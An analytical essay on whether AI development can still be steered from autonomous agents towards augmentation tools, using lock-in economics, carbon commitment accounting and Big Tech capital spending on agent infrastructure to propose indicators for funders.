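# Indicators of whether it is too late to change the dominant way of working with AI

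## What is being contested, and what it would mean to be too late

AI products differ in how much of a job they leave to the person using them. An *augmentation tool* is an AI system designed to keep a person directing the work and exercising judgement throughout. An *autonomous agent* is one that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it without a person directing each one. At the end of 2024, companies began to market agents as the next big advance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues noted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Development has moved towards agents since. Some economists and technologists would prefer more of that effort to go into augmentation tools. Before spending anything, a foundation that shares their preference has to ask whether the direction can still change.

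### One brief, written twice

A legal brief is the written argument that a court reads before it rules. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), lists brief-writing among the jobs that have no single best method and depend on judgement.

With an augmentation tool, a lawyer reads the file, decides which two arguments to run and starts her research. The tool suggests search terms, summarises a judgment when she clicks on it, points to a precedent she has missed and offers to finish a sentence. She uses some of this and ignores the rest. With an autonomous agent, she uploads the file and asks for a brief. The agent splits the job into subtasks, searches the case law, picks the arguments, drafts the brief, checks its citations and returns a finished document, which she reads and signs.

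There are several possible arrangements between these two. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They take one research request through all five, keeping the model, its software tools and the computer the same so that only the design changes. The brief can be taken through the levels in the same way. As an operator, the lawyer does all the planning and the system helps when asked. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the system has drafted, chooses the arguments herself, delegates the reading of precedents, and can take back any step. As a consultant, she comments on a draft and asks for changes, but may be unable to edit it directly. As an approver, she only gives consent, and as an observer, she only watches.

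Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require even a very capable system to consult its user before every action. One product can therefore offer both ways of working, and many do. A typical coding assistant can complete a line as the programmer types it, or take over a whole task in an "agent mode".

Mitchell and colleagues also treat being an agent as a matter of degree, but their scale measures how much of the program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. Further up, the output determines which software tools the program calls, and then whether the program keeps going. At the top, the model writes and runs new code. The two scales can place the same system differently. A system that runs its own multi-step searches is high on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but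 if it stops to divide the work with the lawyer, Feng and colleagues would put it at their second level, where they also put Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent.

Agents are hard to count because there is no agreement on what qualifies as one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and contrasts those of two leading developers. OpenAI's definition emphasizes systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes models that direct their own processes and tool use. For example, a lawyer who argues back and forth with a system that picks its own searches is using an agent by Anthropic's definition, but arguably not by OpenAI's.

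A tool also doesn't count as augmentation just because a person is involved. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an "Aviation Maintenance Automator" that watches through a camera on a mechanic's hard hat and tells an untrained worker what to do. The worker does all the physical work but doesn't direct any of it. Their contrasting "Assistant" recommends tests and procedures to a trained technician, who needs experience to use it well. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a real case from radiology. When the diagnostic program CheXpert disagreed with a radiologist, she could follow the software's statistical best guess or her own judgement, but she had no way to work through the disagreement.

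### Popular, better, impossible to displace

An *interaction paradigm* is the dominant division of work between people and AI systems, along with the products, training methods and habits built around it. For example, law would have an agent paradigm if firms set prices, hired and trained staff on the assumption that software delivers complete briefs, even if some lawyers still used AI as a tool for their own drafting. *Lock-in* is a state in which leaving an established technology takes more money or effort than its users are willing to spend, even if they would prefer the alternative. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how a run of early adoptions can cause it.

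People who say that agents have won may mean any of several things. They may mean that agents are widely used, but a law firm might buy an agent because clients ask about AI, or because the vendor is selling below cost, and drop it a year later. They may mean that agents are better, so that a firm with nothing invested in either agents or tools would get more for its money from an agent. That could change within a year if the tools improve. Or they may mean that agents can no longer be displaced, which depends on the cost of leaving. A firm might have moved its precedent library into one vendor's format, stopped hiring junior researchers and promised its clients fixed prices. Its partners could come to prefer the tool and still keep the agent, because rebuilding all of that would cost more than switching is worth to them.

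Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Sales figures help measure popularity, but showing superiority requires comparing results on the same work. Assessing displacement requires finding out what leaving would require and who might take that on.

### Too late for whom

MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, an account of a panel that included Acemoglu, warns that design choices become much harder to redirect once organisations have widely adopted AI systems. This is plausible, but nobody can test it without specifying for whom redirection becomes harder, with how much money, and starting when.

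A *window* is the period in which an actor with a stated budget could still change the paradigm. If C(t) is the cost of changing it for someone who starts at date t, the window is open for an actor with budget B as long as B is at least C(t). Suppose, with invented numbers, that shifting legal work towards augmentation tools would cost $20 million today and that the cost doubles every year. A foundation with $50 million then has about 16 months to start, and a government programme with $1 billion has more than five and a half years. Between those two deadlines, it is too late for the foundation but not for the government.

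Nobody knows C(t), so a funder needs indicators, which are observable quantities whose values should differ depending on whether the window is open or closed. An actor's influence also depends on more than its money. Acemoglu and colleagues report that government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023. They also note that federal incentives and penalties under a 2009 law helped electronic health records spread from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. A purchaser of that size could redirect hospital software long after it was too late for a private grant-maker, which can fund research, standards or early products.

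How hard it is to change direction also depends on what counts as change. Few of those who want a different direction want to abolish agents. Acemoglu and colleagues say the right answer is both automation and collaboration, and The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) quotes Autor on steering AI "modestly". Keeping a strong minority of augmentation tools in use should be easier than making them the norm, so it should remain possible for longer.

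### The argument that the market underinvests

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson hold that the direction of AI can change. At the launch of their paper, Johnson called the present path "avoidable", and Acemoglu added that government could not alter it alone. They want more "pro-worker" AI, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This category is narrower than augmentation tools. A tool that helps an electrician strip cable faster leaves her in charge but may lower the price of her work. A tool that lets paralegals write briefs helps them but exposes lawyers to competition. The three economists distinguish five types of technology and count only one as unambiguously pro-worker, namely technology that creates new tasks requiring new expertise.

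They argue that pro-worker tools should raise output, so profit-seeking firms should want to buy them and developers should want to build them. They think this is mostly not happening, though they concede that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. Such tools may be infeasible or less profitable, or may seem pointless to firms that expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would exceed human abilities across the board, within a few years. They doubt that these reasons are a full explanation, so they also examine incentives.

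On the buyers' side, managers may care about things other than total output. In a firm at odds with its union, automation strengthens management's bargaining position. Even without a union, some workers earn *rents*, pay above what they could get elsewhere, because the firm depends on what they know. Making those workers replaceable moves the rents to shareholders. Owners can therefore gain from automation that reduces total output. For example, if a firm's output is worth 100, workers might receive 40 and owners 60. If automation cuts output to 95 and the workers' share to 25, the owners receive 70. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks.

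Developers pass the bias along by building what buyers ask for, and path dependence adds to it. The leading AI firms have organised their expertise and sales around automation software for large companies, and may see pro-worker products as a threat to their main source of profit. Start-ups that build on the incumbents' platforms, or hope to sell technology to them, have the same incentive to favour automation. Pro-worker products may also need years of investment, whereas automation is ready for sale, and workers may resist tools that demand new skills.

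The last part of the argument is that the AI field has an ideology in which AGI is the highest goal, and that this ideology shapes what firms, researchers and funding agencies choose to work on. Some developers disagree, including Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that has criticised the pursuit of autonomy.

For a funder, these causes have different implications. If tools are scarce only because the market is young, the authors expect the shortage to correct itself eventually. The incentive to capture rents is a persistent bias, but nothing in the argument suggests it will be worse in 2028 than in 2026. Path dependence, however, can make it harder to switch to another kind of product with every year of investment in the current one. The paper therefore gives a reason to think the direction is distorted and explains how a window could close, but doesn't estimate how fast. The authors' confidence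 also varies between versions. In the Hamilton Project version, Acemoglu and colleagues write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while in the working paper's abstract they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can tell which technologies belong in the category. Expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, and a technology that expands workers' capabilities usually makes expertise less scarce, so the two halves of the definition conflict. Gans points to education, which has always spread skills that used to earn a premium. By this definition, universal literacy would count as only ambiguously good for workers, and he doubts that the definition's proponents believe this. He adds that their policy proposals, from tax reform to looser occupational licensing, do not follow clearly from any identified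 market failure.

The paper offers a partial answer. When a technology creates work that nobody did before, capability and value can rise together, because there are no existing workers to undercut. US statistical agencies did not recognise data scientist as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 of them. The paper also argues that a technology can be socially desirable without being pro-worker, which makes the education example somewhat less troubling. But it acknowledges that pure cases are rare, and its verdicts are tentative. It judges that an AI search tool for patent examiners is probably pro-worker if the tool allows deeper comparisons, and possibly not if the tool only speeds up the existing job.

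Gans is right on the narrow point, and it matters for measurement. Whether a product is pro-worker depends on effects on wages and demand that may take years to appear, but an observer can check in the product today who directs the work. The distinction between augmentation tools and agents is therefore more usable, though we still need to ask whether workers gain.

### A choice that may be closing

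Others agree that the direction can change but think little time remains. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025), a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, describes a mechanism that does not depend on how AI firms are organised. He expects ordinary people to pay for AI that keeps them economically useful. Their demand can support a large market while they have wages to spend. If automation removes enough of those wages, the market shrinks, and augmentation may become too expensive compared with the alternatives. He therefore thinks "now is the moment to intervene".

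He thinks augmentation has the advantage before that threshold. There are more individual customers for it than there are companies looking to automate, and individuals let a developer test and revise a product faster than large firms do. Both should bring down costs. But the same process can reverse once customers lose their purchasing power.

Drago does not say where the threshold lies, and his company builds the kind of product he recommends. His case also relies on a judgement from October 2025 that augmentation was more economically useful than agents. A year of progress in agents can weaken that premise without anyone being locked in. His account does suggest watching whether individuals keep the money and the inclination to buy augmentation tools for themselves.

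### The claim that no window ever existed

Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy, calls the choice between agents and tools "a false choice" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). In its view, agents that fully substitute for human labour will come whatever anyone prefers, and people can only speed up their arrival or wait for others to build them.

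The argument is partly historical and partly economic. Historically, inventions tend to arrive soon after their prerequisites do, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Irrigation, currency and bureaucracy arose in societies that had no contact with one another. Barnett and colleagues infer that people discover the order of technologies and have little freedom to choose it. They accept that societies have held back nuclear power, but say that this was easy because coal and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and they spread despite efforts to stop them.

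They argue that AI resembles the weapons because it promises gains in nearly every kind of work, and a country that declined it would fall behind. They also argue that augmentation would not satisfy the demand. If cleaners get better vacuums, each room still needs a cleaner, whereas a thousand robots that clean without help can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They grant that AI will augment labour in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but they expect full substitutes to be far more competitive over the long run.

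Drago replies that people have not always used the technologies within their reach. Mesoamerican societies, for example, put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, yet had no carts. He also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, because if any technology that a society gave up must have lacked a decisive advantage, no case could count against it. Jan Kulveit objects that the argument leaves out agency, especially the chance that humanity gets better at acting together. Keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, notes in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out but barely argues that the automated world will be good.

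The economic part is stronger than the historical one. Simultaneous invention shows that a technology was going to appear, but it is weak evidence of how widely people would use it, in what form, or alongside what alternatives, which are the things a funder might influence. The room-cleaning example shows a real limit on any tool that needs a person present. How much this limit matters depends on whether the system does the job well enough without one, which is easier to judge when the job is cleaning a floor than when it is writing a legal brief.

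Much of the conflict also softens once the claims are given a time frame. Barnett and colleagues make a claim about the long run and allow that delay and regulation may be possible. Someone could accept that claim and still think that a $50 million programme starting in 2027 would change how lawyers work for fifteen years.

### Why adoption figures do not settle it

If Barnett and colleagues are right, a funder would be wrong to read rising agent adoption as a sign of lock-in. Suppose nine in ten law firms use agents for their briefs, the share is still growing and almost none go back. This could happen because agents are better, but it could also happen if agents were worse and firms could not afford to leave.

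The usual way to express this is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if the window is closed than if it is open. Suppose 90% adoption has a probability of 0.8 if firms are locked in, and also 0.8 if agents are winning on merit and a better tool could still displace them. The ratio is then 1, so the adoption figure gives the funder no evidence about whether the window is closed.

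Other observations can separate the two cases. If firms choose agents because they are better, a new firm with no old systems should choose them too, and an established firm should keep them even when someone else offers to pay for the switch. If firms are locked in to a worse product, both should tend to choose the tool. Neither test is conclusive. A new firm may pick agents because the lawyers it can hire have trained only on agents, which means the whole profession is locked in. Today's tools may also lose a fair comparison because developers have spent so little on them. The agents' superiority would then be partly a result of the underinvestment that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

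Where firms are locked in, a funder that can afford it should help pay for switching. If agents are ahead only for now, the funder should pay for better tools. If Mechanize is right and the advantage is permanent, neither will change the paradigm permanently, and a funder worried about workers would do better to spend on how people share the gains.

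## How lock-in is measured: adoption models and the energy precedent

A funder who cannot judge lock-in from adoption figures needs other measures. One, from economic theory, is the lead at which a product has so many users that buyers start choosing it even though they like another product better. Energy research provides several more, including the price at which a power station's owner would close it early.

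### Two technologies, two kinds of buyer

Most later work on lock-in starts from the model Arthur built in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, appeared in 1989 after 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the original.

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment fails, and cannot wait. Each buyer chooses the technology that then offers them the higher payoff, and keeps it. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Payoffs also depend on nA and nB, the numbers of earlier buyers who chose each technology.

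| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (prefers A) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S (prefers B) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The first term in each cell is what the technology is worth to that buyer if nobody else uses it. The second is the benefit of other people's adoption, with r and s as the return per additional adopter. Returns are positive if makers learn from use and improve the product, or if users gain from compatibility. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

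Let A be agents, B augmentation tools and the buyers law firms. A firm that prefers tools will nevertheless buy the agent when

aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB

which rearranges to

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

The left side is the agents' lead, and the right side is the preference gap divided by the return per additional adopter. Once the lead passes that value, both types of firm choose agents, so every later choice adds to the lead. The same calculation for type R gives the lead tools would need to shut out agents.

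With a preference gap of 10 and a return of 0.1 per adopter, the critical lead is 100 firms. If developers make the tool better by 5, the gap becomes 15 and the critical lead rises to 150. A market where agents lead by 120 firms would therefore no longer be locked in after the improvement, even though no firm has changed its software.

### What a market share leaves out

Arthur writes A's market share as 0.5 + d/2n, where d is A's lead in buyers and n is the number of buyers so far. A can therefore have the same share in two markets but very different leads, as these invented examples show.

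| Firms so far | Share using agents | Agents' lead | Locked if the critical lead is 100? | Locked if it is 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 20 | No | No |
| 400 | 60% | 80 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 55% | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50.6% | 120 | Yes | No |

The most evenly divided market in the table may be locked in even though the most lopsided one is open, which is normal in the model. To an observer who doesn't know the order in which firms will arrive, each new firm seems equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Starting from an even split, the lead takes about 10,000 arrivals on average to reach 100 in either direction. In a market of that size, a lead of 100 is a share of 50.5%, so if the market locks in at that lead, the shares will still look nearly even.

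A better tool can reopen a market and still lose. If both types of firm value the improvement of 5, agents need a lead of 150 to shut out tools, while tools need a lead of only 50 to shut out agents. Starting from an agent lead of 120, agents still win about 85% of the time, because the random walk starts 30 away from the lead they need and 170 away from the lead tools need.

Arthur calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can still affect later choices. A locked market is not flexible in this sense. With these numbers, a funder who wants every arriving firm to take the tool must offer 30 per firm when agents lead by 200, and 110 when they lead by 1,000. Bringing the lead back to 100 costs about 2,500 in the first case and 58,500 in the second, which is 23 times as much for a reduction nine times as large. If AI adoption worked this way, the cost of changing the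 paradigm would rise much faster than the agents' lead, and small funders would drop out early.

In Arthur's model, two technologies cannot share the market forever while returns keep rising, so a subsidy is either too small to bring the loser back or large enough to drive the winner out. If the same is true of AI, a subsidy could not permanently keep augmentation tools in use as a strong minority. But Arthur also shows that both technologies can survive if returns level off, and he gives an example where both survived because users' needs differed. Ring-frames and mules shared cotton spinning into the 1920s because mules could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades. Litigators and contract lawyers may also have different enough needs to keep two kinds of AI tool in use.

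Real buyers don't come in two types either. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (2008) replaces the two types with a bell-shaped spread of preferences. Arthur expected such a spread to turn the sharp threshold into a gradual one, with more buyers switching as the lead grows. Buyers in his model also keep what they bought, whereas a firm can cancel a subscription, so for software the lead should be measured in current users.

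### When the results get worse and people stay

Arthur's buyers at least get a technology that improves as it spreads. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, drops that assumption for AI. The paper covers ways of using AI that range from treating every output as something to argue with to accepting it by default. The benefit to a user of following one of these paths is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n.

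Here n is the number of people on the same path and P(n) is the quality of the outcome. C is the cost of the process, mainly effort, so P(n)/C is quality per unit of effort. The last term, which comes from Arthur, is the gain from doing as others do. Hila adds the condition that P falls as n rises, though in the accompanying text quality can improve at first and decline only past a critical level of adoption. Quality falls because undetected errors spread and people who delegate lose some of their ability to judge the results.

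Suppose a brief scores 60 for quality and takes a lawyer two hours, so that P/C is 30. Each additional user lowers quality by 0.1 and adds 0.1 in coordination gains, perhaps because courts and clients come to expect the same format and speed. After 200 users join, quality is down to 40 and P/C to 20, but coordination adds 20. Each lawyer's total has risen from 30 to 40, while the briefs have become a third worse. The equation omits the clients, who bear much of that loss.

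Hila describes how this could lead users who would rather check everything to accept outputs by default, because most of their competitors already do and work faster. The paper also allows for other outcomes. A minority of users may keep insisting on verification, or institutions may impose standards that make checking worthwhile. Even full delegation can become unstable if errors multiply and buyers can no longer tell good work from bad.

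All of this is theory, and Hila estimates neither r nor the rate at which quality falls. The theory does suggest grading finished work separately from tracking whether customers renew. If renewals held up while blind-graded quality fell, it would be hard to attribute them to better agents, although firms might also be renewing because they are content with worse briefs at a much lower price.

### Was there something better to be had?

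Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, object that economists were too quick to infer from the persistence of early choices that markets get stuck with bad products. They separate three situations, which the law firm can illustrate. In the first, the firm cannot leave agents cheaply, but no other choice would have served it better. In the second, tools turn out to be better, but nobody could have known this when the firm chose. In the third, people knew or could have found out that tools were better, and there was a workable way of getting them, but firms still ended up with agents. Only the third is a market failure by their standard. "Workable" takes into account the cost of organising the change, so if coordinating a move to tools would cost more than the move is worth, staying with agents is the right decision.

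They think such failures are rare because somebody could profit from preventing them. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model has no such owner, since he assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody sets prices strategically. Those assumptions are reasonable for a convention like which side of the road people drive on. AI products have owners, and investors who will finance years of losses, so the objection applies to them with some force.

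Video recorders are their main example. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the theory, lists VHS among the inferior technologies that won. Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had nearly the whole American market for almost two years. Its first tapes held one hour. VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977 with machines that recorded for four hours, when Beta could record for two. Within months VHS was outselling Beta, and by mid-1979 it was doing so by more than two to one. Beta's world share had fallen to 12% by 1983. Of four comparisons in *Consumer Reports*, two found the VHS picture better, one preferred Beta and one found no difference.

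Sony's near-monopoly therefore lasted about two years against a rival with one advantage that customers cared about. This is consistent with Arthur's threshold, since Sony had sold few machines compared with the number still to be sold. But it is a reason to be cautious about inferring lock-in from the early dominance of agents.

To meet the objection, a funder would need dated evidence that, when firms were choosing, augmentation tools did better on the same work, counting quality and cost. It would also need a worked example of a firm that switched and had a net gain after all costs, including retraining. The hardest part is explaining why no one who stood to gain had already organised the change.

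Acemoglu and colleagues' argument about rents is one possible explanation. In the earlier example, automation gained the owners 10 and cost the workers 15. The workers could have paid the owners 12 to keep the old arrangement, and both sides would have been better off than under automation. Perhaps the workers could not act together, or did not trust management to keep the deal. Liebowitz and Margolis would then ask whether anyone could have solved that problem for less than the five units of output lost, which nobody has shown for AI.

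The test does not work for the popular claim that tools would be better by now if developers had spent as much on them as on agents. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the same claim about electric cars and point out that nobody can refute it, because it depends on what people would have learned in a history that did not happen. A funder could still try a small version by paying to bring one tool in one field of law up to the standard of the best agents, then comparing the two.

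Even if the objection is right, it shows only that lock-in does little harm to total wealth. A market can be locked into a good product, so whether the dominant way of working with AI can still be changed is a separate question from whether changing it would be worth the money. A funder may also care about how the gains are divided as well as their size.

### How energy researchers put numbers on it

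Davis and Socolow's *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* is the standard reference for a method used in energy that counts a power plant's lifetime emissions in the year it opens. Skeptical Science, a climate website, puts the life of a new coal plant at 40 to 60 years. A plant that emitted 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would therefore commit 160 to 240 million tonnes when it opened. For an existing plant, the commitment is its annual emissions times the years it has left. If the same plant had 25 years left, it would emit another 100 million tonnes unless its owner closed it early.

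Adding up such commitments and comparing them with a limit on total emissions gives a kind of deadline. A journalist quoted by Skeptical Science worked out from the study that by 2018 nobody should build another car, home, factory or power plant unless it was carbon neutral or replaced an old one. Davis told him that the numbers were broadly correct, though the study had not gone that far. Change is still possible after such a deadline, but meeting the limit then requires people to scrap things that still work, which costs more.

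*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) uses four measures to compare the speed, strength and scale of lock-in across technologies.

The first measure is how long the equipment normally lasts. The second is its excess commitment, the lifetime emissions of equipment that would be installed between 2015 and 2030 on a high-emissions path but not on a low-emissions path that limits warming to 2°C. If a country would build two coal plants a year on the first path and one on the second, its excess commitment grows by one plant's lifetime emissions each year. The third is the carbon price at which it would pay to scrap the equipment early. The fourth is a rough proxy for the institutions, skills, lobbying and habits that grow up around a technology. It is the technology's expected market share in 2030 on the high-emissions path divided by its share on the low-emissions path. Coal's shares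 were 44% and 23%, which gives a score of 1.9.

| | Coal power | Gas power | Conventional cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal life | About 45 years | Decades | Relatively short |
| Excess commitment, 2015–2030 (billion tonnes of CO2) | 200 | 25 | 14 |
| Carbon price needed for early replacement (per tonne) | About $30 | $20 | Over $1,000 |

Coal accounts for most of the 270 billion tonnes of excess commitments in the study, yet a fairly low carbon price would be enough to get it replaced. Cars wear out much sooner, but replacing them early is extremely expensive, so it is cheapest to switch to a different kind of car when the owner is already buying one.

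The carbon price measures a general advantage that existing plants have over new ones. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares only its running costs with the full cost of a new one, including construction. The money already spent is a *sunk cost*, the part of an investment that the owner can't recover by selling the asset or using it for something else. A plant can therefore keep running long after anyone would choose to build another like it.

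These results depend heavily on the two scenarios, which came from the International Energy Agency. Erickson and co-authors name gas as one of the largest uncertainties, because gas prices fluctuate and experts disagree about how much gas a low-carbon world would use. They added the price measure because average lifetimes don't account for early retirement.

### From power stations to software

The comparison between running costs and full costs applies to software in almost the same way. Suppose a law firm pays $300 a brief to run its agent, and an augmentation tool would cost $250. Moving the precedent library and retraining the staff would cost $200,000, or $200 a brief over the next thousand briefs. The firm compares $300 with $450 and keeps the agent, so someone would have to offer it $150 a brief to switch. The $200,000 is a *switching cost*, what a user must spend or give up to move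 to another way of working.

Now suppose the agent's vendor withdraws the old version, and adapting to the new one would cost the firm $180,000. Staying would then cost $480 a brief, so the firm would leave without a subsidy. As with cars, the timing of replacement matters as much as the price. A funder could get more for its money by watching for contract renewals and forced upgrades than by paying firms to leave mid-contract.

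Commitment accounting can also be partly applied to AI, because a three-year contract or a decision to stop training junior researchers is visible before its effects appear in usage statistics. But there is no common unit like the tonne for adding up these commitments, and no agreed limit to compare the total with. There are also no published scenarios that compare a world of agents with a world of tools, so an analyst who wants to calculate an excess has to invent the alternative.

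Equipment lifetime is the measure that transfers worst to AI. Erickson and co-authors suggest that policymakers might concentrate on equipment that lasts longer than some planning threshold, such as ten years. Hardly any AI product would qualify, so their method, read literally, would put software near the bottom of any list of lock-in risks, which seems wrong. Arthur's examples of lock-in include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways. The computers and carriages wore out many times over, but each replacement had to fit what was already there. Arthur thought the most common kind of lock-in in practice occurs when people adopt something for good reasons and conditions later change, but by then users and related equipment have adapted to it.

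In software, then, the things to measure are those that outlast a version, such as file formats, job descriptions, staff skills, contracts and laws. Short product lives give customers more chances to leave, but they leave only if these other things allow it.

### Five tests for an indicator

These models and measurements suggest five questions to ask of any proposed sign that the window is closing.

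1. Is the sign specific to agents? Erickson and co-authors count only the equipment that a low-emissions path would not have included. In the same way, spending that would happen in a world of augmentation tools too cannot show that agents have displaced them.

2. How costly is reversal? The answer should be a sum of money, and it should say who would have to pay. It depends on sunk costs, on switching costs and on how much of the investment consists of *redeployable assets*, which would keep most of their value if the paradigm changed.

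3. Does the sign lead or lag? A new plant's future emissions are predictable on the day it opens, but they take decades to show up in the air. Market share in Arthur's model lags badly, since it can stand near 50% when the contest is already over.

4. How well does it separate an open window from a closed one? Beta's near-monopoly looked much as it would have looked if the market had been locked. The likelihood ratio expresses this.

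5. Does the source gain from the answer? Liebowitz and Margolis suspect that rival advertising exaggerated people's memories of how different the two video formats were. In AI, many of the figures come from companies that sell agents, and some from companies that sell the alternative. There is a further problem with such sources. Arthur found that buyers' expectations about which technology will prevail can make lock-in worse, so a vendor that persuades customers the contest is over may help to end it.

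Two possible signs of lock-in in legal work illustrate how the tests apply. The first is the share of firms that use agents. The second is the number of firms that would switch in a trial where a neutral party offered to pay the full cost of switching.

| Test | Share of firms using agents | Share that leave when someone pays the moving costs |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to agents? | Yes, if the survey counts tools separately | Yes |
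| Cost of reversal? | Unknown | The trial measures it |
| Leads or lags? | Lags | Available whenever someone runs the trial |
| Separates open from closed? | Poorly | Fairly well, since firms that prefer agents should stay |
| Does the source gain? | Often, if vendors supply the figures | Little, if the organiser sells neither product |

Some of the tests matter more than others. A sign is useless if it would look the same whether or not the window is open, or whether firms were buying agents or tools. A source with a stake in the result is a smaller problem, because a funder can discount its figures or pay someone else to collect them. How much a lag matters depends on how much time there is to act. A sign that appears two years late might still be useful to a government with five years, but it would come too late for a foundation with 16 months.

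## Spending on data centres and agent infrastructure

Data-centre spending is the most cited sign of commitment, and it is easy to look up because listed companies report it every quarter. Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on *capital expenditure*, which covers buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) quarterly tally in *Follow the CAPEX*. It was also 84% of their total for 2024.

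| Billions of dollars | Spent July–September | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in July | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The totals vary a little with the accounting. For example, Fitzgerald includes finance leases for Amazon, while Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* puts the company's capital spending for the quarter at $77.3 billion. But spending is clearly rising, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

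For a funder, the question is how much of this money would lose its value if people went back to directing the work themselves.

### What the money buys

Most of the spending goes on computers. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Some of the total has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, of which only $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud-computing division.

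Microsoft's split is similar. Finance chief Amy Hood told investors in October that roughly three-quarters of the quarter's spending went on short-lived assets, according to a third-party transcript, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). These were mainly GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation for running AI models, and CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Chief executive Satya Nadella called the result "a fungible fleet", meaning that Microsoft can move capacity from one use to another. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported that he had also used the word "fungible" a year earlier.

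The claim that these purchases are flexible is technically sound, though Microsoft has an interest in making it after just spending $45 billion. A model that finishes a lawyer's sentence can run on the same chips as one that writes her whole brief, though its serving software may need some changes. Hood also said Microsoft had moved capacity during the quarter, selling customers GPU capacity freed by efficiency gains and renting out underused CPUs that its engineers had found.

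Agents change what companies buy. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that CPUs are "just as important as GPUs" for running agents, which makes sense because an agent spends part of its time running programs and querying databases. But CPUs are also the easiest chips to repurpose, so the hardware that agents most clearly encourage companies to buy may be among the least specific to agents.

### Systems that only agents need

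Other infrastructure would have little use without agents. A sandbox is an isolated machine in which an agent can run code without damaging anything outside it. A hosted browser runs on a provider's servers and lets an agent click through websites. Agent identity systems give each agent its own account and permissions, and agent payment systems let it spend money within limits its user sets.

Microsoft sells infrastructure for AI agents. Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, includes sandboxes, and Agent 365 manages agents' identities and permissions. Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after launch and more than 50 million by October. Microsoft also introduced Execution Containers, which restrict what agents can do on Windows and other systems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the makers of several well-known agents, including OpenAI's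 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, were adopting them.

These figures count agents, but the calculation requires dollar amounts. Microsoft sells Agent 365 in a bundle with its Copilot assistant and its identity and office software, so it is unclear how much customers pay for the agent part. Its new reporting segment, "Agents and Infra", had revenue of $76.8 billion in the latest quarter. *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*, in The Daily Upside, explains that the segment combines cloud computing with Microsoft 365, so the total includes revenue from customers who pay for Word but never use an agent. To get a usable number, a funder would need product-level accounts, or the accounts of specialist firms that sell only sandboxes, hosted browsers or agent payments.

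Even this infrastructure isn't entirely specific to agents. Suppose a law firm has set up accounts for 200 agents and written rules about which client files each may open. If the firm switched to augmentation tools, it would no longer need the accounts, because its lawyers already have logins. The rules would still be of some use, since a tool that searches client files needs limits too. The firm might also keep its sandboxes, so that a tool could test a damages calculation while the lawyer watches.

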